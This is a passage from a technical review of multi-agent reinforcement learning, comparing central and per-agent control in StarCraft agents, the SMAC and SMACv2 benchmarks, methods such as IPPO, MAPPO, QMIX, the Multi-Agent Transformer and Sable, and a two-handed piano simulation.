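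The last stage of the evaluation had only 30 games per race. Opponents did not know whom they were facing, so, as Vinyals and colleagues point out, the ratings do not show how AlphaStar would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses. OpenAI Five faced that kind of test in its public Arena matches.

AlphaStar learned much of its skill from human games. Before any reinforcement learning, a network trained to imitate 971,000 recorded games ranked above 84% of players. In the simplified setting, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method. The recordings were also particularly well suited to training a central controller, because each one shows a single person running a whole side by selecting groups and giving them orders, not what each soldier would do if it made its own decisions.

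### Why the two systems do not settle the question

OpenAI Five made 7.5 decisions per second for each hero, or 37.5 for the team, while AlphaStar made at most 4.4 for a far larger army. Each design suits its game. A Dota 2 hero has its own spells and needs constant attention, and five heroes sharing AlphaStar's cap would each get less than one command per second. In StarCraft, large groups of units often need the same order. If each StarCraft unit had its own instance, hundreds of instances would have to coordinate their spending from one supply of resources, and each new unit would start with an empty memory.

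Both systems reached a very high level, but too much else differed for the results to show which kind of control is better:

- AlphaStar began by imitating people, whereas OpenAI Five began with random weights.
- AlphaStar trained against a league that included exploiters. OpenAI Five trained against its current and past selves.
- AlphaStar played the full game through a camera. OpenAI Five had no camera limit, played with a small selection of heroes and left some decisions to scripts.
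- AlphaStar's opponents were single players, and OpenAI Five's were teams of five people who had to coordinate with one another.

Training both kinds of controller on the same game, with the same data and the same total number of commands, would be a better test, but neither company reported doing this.

### Later agents for the full game

Later agents for the full game have mostly kept a single decision-maker. Mathieu and colleagues used AlphaStar's design but trained their controllers only on recorded human games. Their best controller was rated 1,578, compared with 2,968 for the final AlphaStar on the same scale. They attribute AlphaStar's lead to its practice in live games and to several orders of magnitude more computing power, so the gap is not evidence against central control.

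In *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025) call their system multi-agent, but its agents are advisers. For each race, three small language models, each trained on a different style of play, propose plans for the next three minutes. A larger model combines the proposals into one plan for the whole side. Against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, the system won 82% of its games as Protoss against Zerg, but at most 10% as Terran. Ahn and colleagues think it did worse as Terran because Terran armies need more detailed control of individual units, which the system was not designed to provide.

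A language model can also write the controller as an ordinary program. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), the best program written by GPT-6 Astra won 59 of 60 games across all ten built-in difficulty levels, including those where the opponent cheats. In one session, a coding agent noticed that its program's army wandered near the end of a game because the program had no record of where the enemy's buildings were. The agent changed the program so that several squads searched systematically at once, and it won the rematch in about a third of the time. One controller can therefore divide an army into groups that work in different places. However, the built-in opponents are a fairly low standard. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), programs that language models wrote in an hour for the original StarCraft won at most 7% of their games against three of the best human-written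 programs.

Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* (2026), in which language-model agents played the original StarCraft live, describes a problem with divided control. OpenAI's Codex often created subagents for the economy, unit production and the army. They communicated little, so the army subagent sent each new unit straight into an attack while the others were planning a larger force. The subagents coordinated much better when Swerdlow helped direct them. These are one observer's impressions, and Codex still beat the other systems. But AlphaStar could not have had this problem, because one network made all three kinds of decision.

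A compromise is to plan centrally and leave the details to local controllers. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), a language model directs a team whose members act through faster trained policies. The planner's slowness matters less because it does not have to issue every command. In a game other than StarCraft, the combined system won 25.6% of its 90 games against human teams, while trained policies without the planner won 1.1%.

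Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of control in *JEV-Star*. In full games, a fast model called JEV chose one command at a time for the whole side, at most once per second, while GPT-6 Astra updated the overall plan about once a minute. The system won all four of its games against opponents that did not cheat, including two at the highest non-cheating level. It lost its one game against an opponent that could see more of the map than the rules allow.

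For short battles, Ma and colleagues had JEV choose each unit's action separately. All the choices used the same view of the battle and the same plan, but none took account of what the other units were about to do. Ma and colleagues call this centralised control because the view is shared, but in this report's terms it is independent-instance control. The system won only 7 of 105 battles. Units often failed to step back from nearby enemies while their weapons reloaded, and healers clashed over patients. The game rejected 500 healing orders because another healer was already treating the same patient. In 378 later decisions, a healer could choose either a patient it had already been refused or a different one, and it chose the refused patient 243 times. These clashes show that a shared view and a shared plan are not enough to divide up the work when each unit chooses alone.

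## StarCraft unit battles with one agent per unit

AlphaStar could send twelve soldiers forward with one command, so the soldiers never had to coordinate with one another. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, which uses the same game but has a separate instance control each soldier. It leaves out the economy and keeps only short battles. SMAC became perhaps the most popular test of cooperative learning, and researchers used its scores to argue about whether agents need central information during training.

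### The battles

SMAC has 14 standard battles, with 2 to 27 units on the learning side. The game's built-in script controls the enemy. The learning team wins if it kills every enemy unit before time runs out.

Each instance sees only what is within a distance of nine from its soldier. For every visible unit, it receives the distance, direction, health, shield and type, and for visible teammates also their last actions. These observations don't distinguish dead teammates from those out of range. At each step, the instance can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy within a distance of six. It has between 7 and 70 possible actions, depending on the battle. Samvelyan and colleagues also disabled the units' automatic return fire, so a soldier attacks only when its instance orders it to.

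All units receive the same reward, which depends on damage to enemies, kills and victory. SMAC's rules allow any central information during training but require decentralised execution in tests.

Good players concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, because a wounded enemy deals as much damage as a healthy one. They also avoid wasting shots. If an enemy has 12 health left and each shot removes 6, two soldiers should shoot it and a third should pick another target. The third soldier's best action therefore depends on what the other two are doing at that moment. Another skill is kiting, in which soldiers with long-range weapons retreat from enemies that fight at close range, stopping now and then to shoot.

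Some battles require a specific tactic. In one called corridor, six zealots (strong close-range fighters) face 24 zerglings (weak, fast ones) and have to block a narrow passage to avoid being surrounded. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a script that sends the whole team to attack the nearest enemy until it dies. The script did fairly badly across the 14 battles, so concentrating fire is not enough.

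### Independent PPO and MAPPO

In the three training methods that dominate work on SMAC, each unit picks its own action during play, and the units usually share one set of weights.

Independent PPO, or IPPO, trains a policy and a critic that both see only one unit's observation. The critic's output V(oᵢ) estimates how much reward the team will still collect, given what unit i observes. After each action, the method compares the result with this estimate:

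δᵢ = r + γV(oᵢ′) − V(oᵢ)

Here r is the team reward, oᵢ′ is the next observation, and γ, usually 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the critic's estimate was 10, the team then received a reward of 2, and the critic's new estimate is 9. The result is 2 + 0.99 × 9 − 10 = 0.91, which is slightly better than estimated. The advantage Aᵢ adds up these differences over the following steps, with less weight on later ones. If Aᵢ is positive, training makes the action more likely.

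PPO limits how much more likely. Let cᵢ be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Training maximises the average of

min(cᵢAᵢ, clip(cᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ)

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a good action that had a probability of 0.30 brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.36. For a team, this also limits how fast each unit's teammates change.

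MAPPO, short for multi-agent PPO, keeps the same policy and the same clipping but gives the critic the full state s:

δᵢ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a group of enemies is approaching just outside a soldier's view. IPPO's critic has no information about them, so its estimate is too high, and when they arrive, training penalizes whatever the soldier just did. MAPPO's critic receives the full state and has already lowered its estimate. It should give each unit a clearer signal, if it learns to use that much information.

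### QMIX

*QMIX* (2018) introduced the third method, which learns values for actions instead of probabilities. Each unit has a Q-value for each of its own actions, based on its own history. During training, a mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into one value for the team:

Q_team = f(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ; s), where ∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every unit i

The second part means that the team value never falls when one unit's value rises. QMIX ensures this by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. The weights depend on the full state s, so a unit's value can count for a lot in one situation and very little in another.

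Because of this restriction, the units can find the team's best-rated joint action separately, by each picking the action with its own highest value. When five marines fight six, each of the five has 12 actions, so there are 12⁵ = 248,832 joint actions, but the units need to compare only 5 × 12 = 60 values. This also saves computation in training, because Q-learning has to find the best next joint action at every update. After training, the designers can discard the mixing network.

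*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to illustrate what the method can represent. Here the two agents are soldiers who each attack or hold back.

| | Soldier 2 holds | Soldier 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1 holds** | 0 | 1 |
| **Soldier 1 attacks** | 1 | 8 |

Attacking is the better choice for each of the two soldiers, whatever the other does. QMIX can give each soldier a value of 0 for holding and 1 for attacking, and the mixing network can turn these into a team value of 0 if both hold, 1 if only one attacks, and 8 if both attack. Each soldier picks the action with the higher value, so both attack and together they score 8.

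An older method, value decomposition networks, adds the soldiers' values together. It can't represent even this table, because the two diagonals of any table of sums have equal totals, and here they are 0 + 8 and 1 + 1. The error can affect earlier decisions. In a test by Rashid and colleagues, one agent first chose between this game and another that always gave a reward of 7. Value decomposition networks estimated this game's best outcome at only 6.51, so the agent chose the other game. With QMIX, the estimate was correct and the agents scored 8.

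### What QMIX cannot represent

QMIX's restriction prevents it from exactly representing any game in which a unit's ranking of its own actions depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. At the narrow door, each robot should go if the other waits and wait if the other goes. In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) worked out QMIX's closest approximation to such a game when errors on all joint actions count equally. It gives the correct value of 1 to one of the two good outcomes and ⅓ to each of the other three outcomes, which is the average of their true values of 0, 0 and 1. The robots would still get through, because one good outcome has the highest value, but QMIX would rate the other good outcome no higher than a collision.

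*Weighted QMIX* also describes a worse failure, in which the closest fit favours the wrong joint action. It can happen in a game like this one, where charging together is best but charging alone is a disaster:

| | Charge | Hold left | Hold right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Charge** | 10 | −30 | −30 |
| **Hold left** | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hold right** | −30 | 0 | 0 |

To rate the double charge highest, QMIX would have to rate charging alone at least as high as holding. The best fit of that kind gives −15 to everything except the double charge, with a total squared error of 8 × 15² = 1,800. QMIX can reduce the error to 32² + 4 × 8² = 1,280 by giving the correct 0 to the four safe combinations and −22, the average of 10 and four rewards of −30, to the other five. Neither soldier would then ever charge. This is the same relative overgeneralisation as in the climbing game, but here it occurs even if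 the agents have tried every joint action and know its reward. *Weighted QMIX* addresses this by making errors on the most promising joint actions count for more than errors on the rest.

### The 2020 study of independent learning

In the first SMAC results, QMIX did best overall, while independent Q-learning struggled even on some easy battles. Researchers then concentrated on methods that use central information during training. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues questioned this focus by running independent PPO (IPPO) on 16 SMAC maps. It beat QMIX on three of the hardest: corridor; six hydralisks against eight zealots; and three stalkers and five zealots against three stalkers and six zealots. Hydralisks and stalkers are long-range fighters.

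After 10 million steps of training, IPPO won 80% of its battles on corridor, while MAPPO won none. On the map with six hydralisks, IPPO won 60% and MAPPO won 8.95%. The gap was smaller on the third map, where IPPO won 90% and MAPPO won 80%, and the two methods performed almost equally on two easy maps.

But the MAPPO figures came from another research group's paper, so the two methods differed in their code and tuning as well as in the critic's input. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran a closer comparison by giving their own method a critic that received the full state. This version also did much worse than IPPO on a selection of hard maps. Their explanation was that extra information can hinder learning if much of it is irrelevant, as Tan had found earlier with the hunters.

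The "independent" units shared policy and critic weights, so the study tested only whether the critic needs information about the whole battle, not whether units can learn separately.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also investigated why IPPO did much better than earlier independent methods. They removed clipping, which limits how far an update can move the policy or the critic's estimates, and the method did poorly on all six maps tested. Clipping the policy was essential, while clipping the critic helped only on some maps. To see whether clipping worked just by making updates smaller, they slowed the unclipped method's learning, but this did not bring the same improvement. They suggest that clipping protects the units from sudden changes in their teammates' behaviour, though the experiment doesn't show this directly.

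### The reply from the MAPPO side

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu et al., 2021) tested both methods with the same code on 23 SMAC maps, including several outside the standard 14. MAPPO no longer scored poorly. The table gives the percentage of battles won on the three disputed maps.

| Map | IPPO, 2020 study | MAPPO, as the 2020 study quoted it | IPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues |
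|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 | 84.4 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 60 | 8.95 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 |

On 22 of the 23 maps, the win rates of IPPO and the better version of MAPPO were within four percentage points of each other. The exception was the battle with the largest learning team, 27 marines against 30, where MAPPO won 93.8% of the time and IPPO 69.5%. These figures are medians of only six training runs, and the runs varied a great deal on the hardest maps, so gaps of four points or less mean little.

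How the critic receives central information seems to matter a lot. SMAC's description of the full state leaves out some facts about the individual unit, such as which actions it can take and how far away its enemies are. A critic that received only this description did worse on the harder maps. Joining all the units' observations includes these facts but makes the input very large, and this also worked badly, especially with many units. Yu and colleagues had the most success when they combined the full state with the unit's own observation, especially when they removed the repeated parts.

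Yu and colleagues also found that MAPPO does worse if it reuses its data too much. PPO normally goes over each batch of experience several times. With 15 passes, MAPPO consistently learned a worse policy, and did particularly badly on corridor, while 5 or 10 passes worked well. Splitting each batch into four parts made it fail on all the maps in that test. They think that heavy reuse changes the policies too much in one update, the problem that clipping is meant to limit. They did not rerun the earlier MAPPO code, so the reason it scored 0 on corridor remains uncertain, but a poor choice of settings or critic input seems much more likely than any general harm from central information.

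Sharing weights made a far larger difference than the choice of critic input. Yu and colleagues trained a version of MAPPO in which each unit had its own policy and critic networks. With the six hydralisks, its win rate fell from 88.3% to 11.4%. In a mixed battle with a healer and nine soldiers, it fell from 90.6% to 13.0%, and on corridor from 100% to 82.2%. On an easy map it hardly changed. The separate networks still trained in the same battles, so their units could adapt to one another. A likely reason is that each hydralisk's network trained on only a sixth of the experience that a shared network gets from every battle.

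A critic with central information may help more when teammates know different things. Yu and colleagues also tested both methods on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The methods scored about the same with two players, but with five, MAPPO averaged 23.04 points out of 25 and IPPO averaged 20.75. In SMAC, nearby units see most of the same battle, so a central critic adds less information.

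### Winning with almost no observations

By 2022, several methods won nearly every battle on most SMAC maps, and the scores above are now mainly of historical interest. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) asked how much these wins showed about teamwork. They trained policies that received only the number of steps since the battle began and which unit they controlled. Such a policy can't see enemies or teammates, so it can only learn a timetable, such as "unit 3 moves left at step 5 and attacks enemy 2 at step 9".

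On at least four maps, a timetable of actions learned with MAPPO did as well as a policy with full observations. On several others it did worse but still won often. Every timetable failed on only four SMAC maps: corridor, the six-hydralisk map, the map with an extra enemy zealot, and five marines against six. These include the three maps on which IPPO had beaten QMIX in 2020, so the dispute about critics did at least concern battles in which units have to react to what they see.

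Ellis and colleagues confirmed the result in another way, by predicting the team value of QMIX-trained teams from the time alone. For most of a battle, the predictions were off by only about 5 to 10%.

Fixed timetables of actions work because SMAC's battles on a given map always begin with the same units in the same places, and the enemy script behaves much the same each time. Small details vary, such as the delay before a unit can shoot again, but often not enough to make the timetable fail.

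A timetable of actions can still include teamwork, such as aiming five soldiers' first shots at the same enemy or sending one soldier forward to draw fire. But the units learn this coordination during training and only carry it out during the battle. As in the small games with shared observations, separate instances do as well as a central controller here because every unit knows the time and can follow its own part of one plan. A high score on such a map therefore can't show that the units respond to one another.

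SMAC also hides little important information from its agents. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent sees something that a teammate needs and cannot see or work out. In SMAC, units start close to their teammates and can see farther than they can shoot, so a unit that attacks whatever comes into range rarely needs to know what the others see.

### The changes in SMACv2

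Ellis and colleagues made three changes in SMACv2. Each battle uses randomly chosen unit types and random starting positions, either with the teams on opposite sides of the map or with the enemy surrounding the learning team. An instance therefore doesn't know in advance which type of unit it will control or where it will start. Sight and attack ranges also differ by unit type, mostly as in the real game.

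Policies that followed a fixed timetable of actions failed on every SMACv2 map. The usual methods did much less well than on the original maps, and they rarely won with 20 units against 23. QMIX generally did somewhat better than MAPPO, though MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training ended. IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically, so MAPPO's central critic again brought little benefit. Each method had only three training runs per map.

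A harder version makes the hidden information matter. Only the first soldier to spot an enemy is sure to see it for the rest of the battle. Each teammate has a fixed chance of seeing that enemy too, and Ellis and colleagues recommend setting this chance to zero. They also stopped telling soldiers which enemies they could attack, since this would reveal which ones were in range. With six soldiers against five, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some battles when every soldier could see normally, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when only the first soldier could see each enemy. Giving teammates a one-half chance of seeing it barely helped.

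This is a larger version of the coin that only one player sees. If the soldiers could pool their observations, each enemy would again be visible to all of them. Without pooling, a soldier has to use its movements and attacks to show its teammates where an enemy is, and the methods seem to have learned little of this signalling.

### Newer tests of whether teammates matter

Researchers still use both the original SMAC and SMACv2. *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) describes results on the original as near-optimal and says later attempts have confirmed that SMACv2 is harder. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) uses five original maps and three SMACv2 maps to test learning from recorded battles. *MA-JEPA* (2026) uses eight original maps. Its agents learn a model that predicts what will happen next. During training, the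 model receives the whole team's actions, because one soldier's attack alone often doesn't determine whether an enemy survives. Each agent still acts on its own history.

Randomising the battles prevents units from following a fixed timetable, but it doesn't guarantee that they pay attention to one another. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) begins with a game designed to require that attention. Four agents with separate networks each choose an action and guess what the others will choose, and correct guesses earn a shared reward. Agents that could see their neighbours' previous actions and had a memory scored 9.97. Agents with no observations and no memory still scored 9.23, because they had settled on habits that were easy to predict. When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed a fixed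 cycle of actions, the scores of all the learned agents dropped to between 4 and 5.

The same kinds of network could learn to watch their partners when they had to. Two agents were trained from the start with those cycling partners, which began each game at a random point in the cycle. Agents with observations and a memory learned to recognise the pattern, but blind agents failed. Tessera and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies more in the tests than in the learning methods.

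They then trained separate networks on five-unit SMACv2 battles in SMAX, a faster imitation of SMAC. Memory helped by a large margin, which suggests that the battles hide information worth remembering. But the units' actions depended only moderately on what they had seen. Knowing a unit's observation gave about 22% of the information needed to predict its action, and knowing its memory contents gave about 33%. In Hanabi the figures were 69% and 32%. The SMAX percentages assume that a unit uses its ten actions equally often. If it mostly uses a few, there is less to predict, and the true percentages are higher.

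A broader audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), covers 37 scenarios from several benchmarks. The agents' actions depended on the past in all of them, but memory significantly improved results in only 43.2% of scenarios. Few benchmarks tested partial observability and coordination together.

The audit also separates coordination over time, where one agent's action affects what a teammate does later, from coordination between actions at the same moment. It found both kinds in the original battles in SMAX, but only coordination over time in the SMACv2 battles. Separate instances can achieve that kind by watching one another. A central controller has its clearest advantage when actions must fit together at the same moment, so SMACv2 may reveal little of that advantage. However, the audit measured what trained agents did, and better teams might gain from simultaneous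 coordination that these agents never learned.

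## Multi-Agent Transformer: choosing the team's actions one after another

In JEV-Star's StarCraft battles, healers kept trying to heal the same unit because each chose without knowing what the others were choosing. One remedy is to let them choose in turn, so that the second healer's choice can depend on the first's. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) presents a controller that works this way, called the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT). At every step, one network receives the whole team's observations and picks the agents' actions in order, and each choice can depend on all the earlier ones.

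The controller chooses the actions one after another, but they all take effect in the game at the same moment. AlphaStar uses a similar sequence to choose the parts of a single command, whereas each step in MAT's sequence chooses one team member's action.

MAT is a central controller because one network uses every agent's observations to pick the joint action. But it makes a separate choice for each agent, so researchers can remove the dependence between those choices and measure how much it helped performance.

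### From observations to actions

A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and its first use was translation. Wen and colleagues treat team control as a similar task, with a sequence of observations going in and a sequence of actions coming out. The network has two halves:

- The encoder receives all the agents' observations at once. It uses attention, a calculation that weighs how much each item in a sequence matters to each other item, to produce a summary for each agent that also reflects what its teammates observe. It also estimates the team's future reward.
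- The decoder receives these summaries and the actions chosen so far, and outputs probabilities for the next agent's action. The controller samples an action, feeds it back into the decoder and moves on to the next agent.

The order of the agents is arbitrary, and Wen and colleagues shuffle it throughout training. They label each observation with a number identifying its agent, which worked much better in their tests than a number for the agent's position in the order. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the order is still a modelling choice, because early agents influence later ones but not the reverse. A poor order may slow learning, but by the chain rule any order can express any joint policy.

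### The advantage decomposition

MAT rests on a theorem from earlier work by Kuba and colleagues about how to divide credit for a joint action. Number the agents in the order in which they choose, and let o be everything the team observes. Q(o, a₁, …, aₘ) is the total reward the team can expect if the first m agents take these actions now and the remaining agents follow their current policies. If no action is fixed yet, this is simply the team's expected reward, V(o). The advantage of agent m's action is

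Aₘ = Q(o, a₁, …, aₘ) − Q(o, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

This is the change in the team's prospects when agent m settles on its action, given what the agents before it have chosen. The theorem states that these changes add up to the advantage of the whole joint action:

Q(o, a₁, …, aₙ) − V(o) = A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ

In the one-line proof, every intermediate Q appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last terms remain. The result holds for any game and any order of agents. Value decomposition networks also add up one number per agent, but each number cannot depend on what teammates are choosing at that moment, so the sum is often wrong. In this decomposition, each agent's term can depend on the earlier agents' choices, and the sum is always exact.

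So if each agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage, the joint action is better than the team's current average.

The two robots at the narrow door make a good example. Suppose both currently toss fair coins, so the team expects ½.

| First robot | Second robot | Team's score | First robot's advantage | Second robot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | Waits | 1 | 0 | +½ |
| Goes | Goes | 0 | 0 | −½ |
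| Waits | Goes | 1 | 0 | +½ |
| Waits | Waits | 0 | 0 | −½ |

The first robot's choice makes no difference to the average score while the second is still tossing a coin, so all the credit or blame goes to the second robot's response. Training therefore teaches the second robot to wait when the first goes and to go when the first waits, while the first can keep tossing its coin. The team then scores 1 every time, and each robot goes through first half the time, whereas separate instances would have to fix in advance who goes. Coordinating random choices in this way would also let the two defenders leave by the same door without being predictable.

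In practice, Wen and colleagues train all the agents' choices with PPO's clipped objective and a single estimate of the joint advantage, rather than calculating a separate advantage for each agent. The second robot still learns the right response because its probabilities depend on the first robot's action, but the training signal is noisier than one might expect from the theorem.

Wen and colleagues also argue that MAT is theoretically guaranteed to improve steadily until it reaches a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its own part alone. That policy may not be the best one. In the climbing game, the joint action with a reward of 7 meets this condition. If agent A chooses first while B is still acting at random, A's safe action looks best, just as it does to independent learners. But unlike an independent learner, B can learn a separate reply to each of A's actions. Once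 it has, A's three actions lead to rewards of 11, 7 and 6, and the best one is obvious, as long as A has kept trying it long enough for B to learn the reply.

### What choosing in turn costs

In a battle of 27 marines against 30, each marine on the smaller team has 36 possible actions. If the team's actions are chosen one after another, there are 27 × 36 = 972 options to consider instead of about 10⁴² joint actions, and each extra marine on the team adds only 36 more.

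The saving depends on the network having learned good probabilities. A choice early in the sequence has to allow for what later agents will do, and the controller doesn't revise it.

Choosing in turn also takes time, since the decoder has to run once for each agent at every step of the game. Training avoids this delay because the recorded data already contain every agent's action. The network can calculate all the probabilities in parallel, with a mask that hides later agents' actions from earlier ones.

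Attention compares every agent with every other, so going from 32 agents to 1,024, a 32-fold increase, multiplies the number of pairs by 1,024. The computation MAT needs therefore grows faster than the number of agents, but far more slowly than the number of joint actions.

### MAT against separate choices

Wen and colleagues also built a decentralised variant, MAT-Dec. It keeps the encoder to estimate future reward in training, but replaces the decoder with a separate actor for each agent. They compared MAT, MAT-Dec and MAPPO on 15 of the original StarCraft maps. The table gives the percentage of battles won on six of them and the average over all 15.

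| Map | MAT | MAT-Dec | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 90.6 | 83.1 | 88.2 |
| 25 marines against 25 | 100 | 86.9 | 100 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 100 | 95.3 | 93.1 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 98.8 | 93.8 | 88.4 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 100 | 100 | 72.5 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 96.5 | 85.3 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 15 maps | 98.6 | 94.8 | 92.7 |

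MAT did at least as well as both other methods on every map. It tied with MAT-Dec on five maps and averaged 3.8 percentage points higher than MAT-Dec across all maps.

MAT and MAT-Dec had the same settings and amount of training, but only MAT's agents choose in turn and have the whole team's observations during play. The 3.8 points therefore cannot all be credited to choosing in turn. An encoder-only version comes closer to separating the two effects, since it pools observations but doesn't choose in turn. Wen and colleagues found that the complete network did better than this version in the two settings they tried, though removing the decoder also makes the network smaller.

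The comparison with MAPPO is even less controlled. Wen and colleagues took MAPPO's settings from the MAPPO paper but tuned MAT themselves. MAPPO had a recurrent memory on 12 of the 15 maps, whereas MAT received only the current observations on all but one. MAT-Dec also beat MAPPO on nine maps and lost on three, so some of MAT's lead came from something other than central control. On the map with three stalkers and five zealots on each side, central control accounted for none of MAT's 27.5-point lead over MAPPO.

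These were also the original maps, many of which can be won by following a fixed schedule of actions, so coordinating in the moment may not have helped much.

MAT's decoder can work through a list of any length, so one network can control teams of different sizes. Wen and colleagues trained it on eight maps with teams of 3 to 25 units, then trained it briefly on new ones. On a map with 27 marines against 30, MAT won no battles before this extra training and 71.2% after it. MAPPO, given the same training, went from 9.4% to 26.8%. MAT-Dec also transferred better than MAPPO, which again suggests that the network's design mattered as well as the way it picks actions.

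### Sable

MAT has no memory of earlier steps, and its attention takes a lot of computation in large teams. *Sable* (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems by replacing attention with retention, which keeps a running summary of everything so far. At each new step, the network multiplies the old summary by a number κ between 0 and 1 and adds the new information. If κ is 0.9, an observation from ten steps ago keeps about 35% of its original weight. The summary doesn't fade between agents within a step, so an agent's place in the order doesn't reduce the weight of its observation. Sable still chooses the agents' actions one after another, passing the summary from each agent to the next.

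Mahjoub and colleagues compared Sable with MAT, MAPPO, independent PPO and other methods on 45 tasks. They gave each method the same tuning budget, 20 million training steps, and ten runs on every task. This is a fairer test of MAT than the original. The scores below run from 0 to 1 within each group of tasks.

| Tasks | Sable | MAT | MAPPO | Independent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots fetching shelves in a warehouse | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
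| StarCraft-like battles (SMAX) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Connector, a grid game | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Foraging | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Simple movement games | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Simulated robot bodies | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Sable was the best method on 34 of the 45 tasks, but MAT clearly beat both MAPPO and independent PPO only in the warehouse tasks, where rewards are rare. It did worse than both in three of the other groups. In the StarCraft-like battles, independent PPO matched MAT even though its agents don't pool observations, choose actions one after another, or use a central critic. Much of MAT's original lead may therefore have come from the choice of tasks and uneven tuning.

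Sable's lead came mostly from its memory of earlier steps. When Mahjoub and colleagues removed that memory, Sable performed about as well as ordinary MAT on the four tasks they tested, even though it still used retention and chose actions in turn. This fits the SMACv2 results, in which memory mattered a great deal for units that acted separately.

Mahjoub and colleagues designed a game called Neom for very large teams. Each agent has to find its place in a repeating pattern, and all agents share one reward. With 1,024 agents, MAT needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory available. Sable ran within that limit and got an estimated 40% to 50% of the agents into the right place. Independent PPO needed little memory and started well, but its performance declined during training. Where MAT could run, Sable beat it only slightly.

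To save memory at this size, Sable's encoder processes the agents in groups of 32 and no longer fully combines all their observations. Control is therefore somewhat less centralized for the largest teams than for small ones.

### Learning teamwork from recordings

Later work applies the same networks to recorded games, where agents can't practise with one another, which makes separate choices riskier. For example, recordings of the two robots at the door might show the left robot going first half the time and the right robot going first the other half, with the team succeeding every time. But if each robot learns separately to copy its own part, each will go with probability ½ and the team will fail half the time. A controller that chooses the robots' actions in turn can copy how the second robot responds to the first robot's choice, as well as the choice itself.

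InstaDeep, the company behind Sable, describes two main problems in its post *Oryx* (2025). One is this danger of learning incompatible strategies. The other is that agents may try actions missing from the recordings, and the network has to guess the value of those actions. This second problem gets worse in larger teams because the recordings cover a smaller share of the joint actions. In the paper *Oryx*, Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues (2025) combine Sable's network with a learning rule that also works through the agents in sequence and favours actions found in the data. They report that this method scales better than others on new recordings of large teams.

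*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one such network on many tasks at once. Performance improved with network size and then levelled off, at a smaller size on easier tasks. The same network learned quite different forms of teamwork. In the warehouse, two agents quickly spread their search across the floor, while in another task agents that had finished moved to a corner, out of their teammates' way.

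### Two hands on one piano

In the StarCraft comparison, central control came with extra information. *MUSIC* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and central control with the same information, using a simulated pair of hands playing the piano. Each hand has 44 muscles and six further controls that move the forearm. A trained lower-level controller operates the muscles 480 times a second, so the policies being compared only have to send it compact commands 60 times a second.

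In the main version, each hand has its own policy. The two policies learn together, and both receive the position and movement of both hands and the upcoming notes. Each hand earns reward for the keys assigned to it, normally the bass clef for the left hand and the treble clef for the right. Both lose reward if either hand presses a wrong key. The hands learned to cross and leap over each other. They averaged 0.94 on 15 test pieces, on a scale where 1 means no missed or wrong notes.

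Xu and colleagues then trained a single network to control both hands, with the same observations and the same general training method. The separate policies learned substantially faster. They also ended up performing better according to the main text, although according to the graph's caption the central policy could reach the same level with about 30% more training.

Since both hands have the same information, the best pair of separate policies should in principle play as well as the best central one. The difference therefore comes from learning. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the smaller set of actions that each separate policy explores. But the rewards also differed. Each separate policy learned from its own hand's results, while the central one learned from the goals of both hands at once, which makes credit assignment harder.

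Central control did better when the music did not specify which hand should play which note. Each key was assigned to the hand with the nearest finger, so a hand could earn more by staying away from all the keys and leaving them to its partner, probably because the reward formula gives the full reward to a hand with no notes to play. A central controller gains nothing by doing this, since it is also responsible for the notes that the other hand misses.

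This failure comes more from the reward than from who picks the actions. OpenAI's early Dota bots stole each other's kills for a similar reason. Giving both hands the same reward might have solved the problem without a central controller, but Xu and colleagues do not report trying it.

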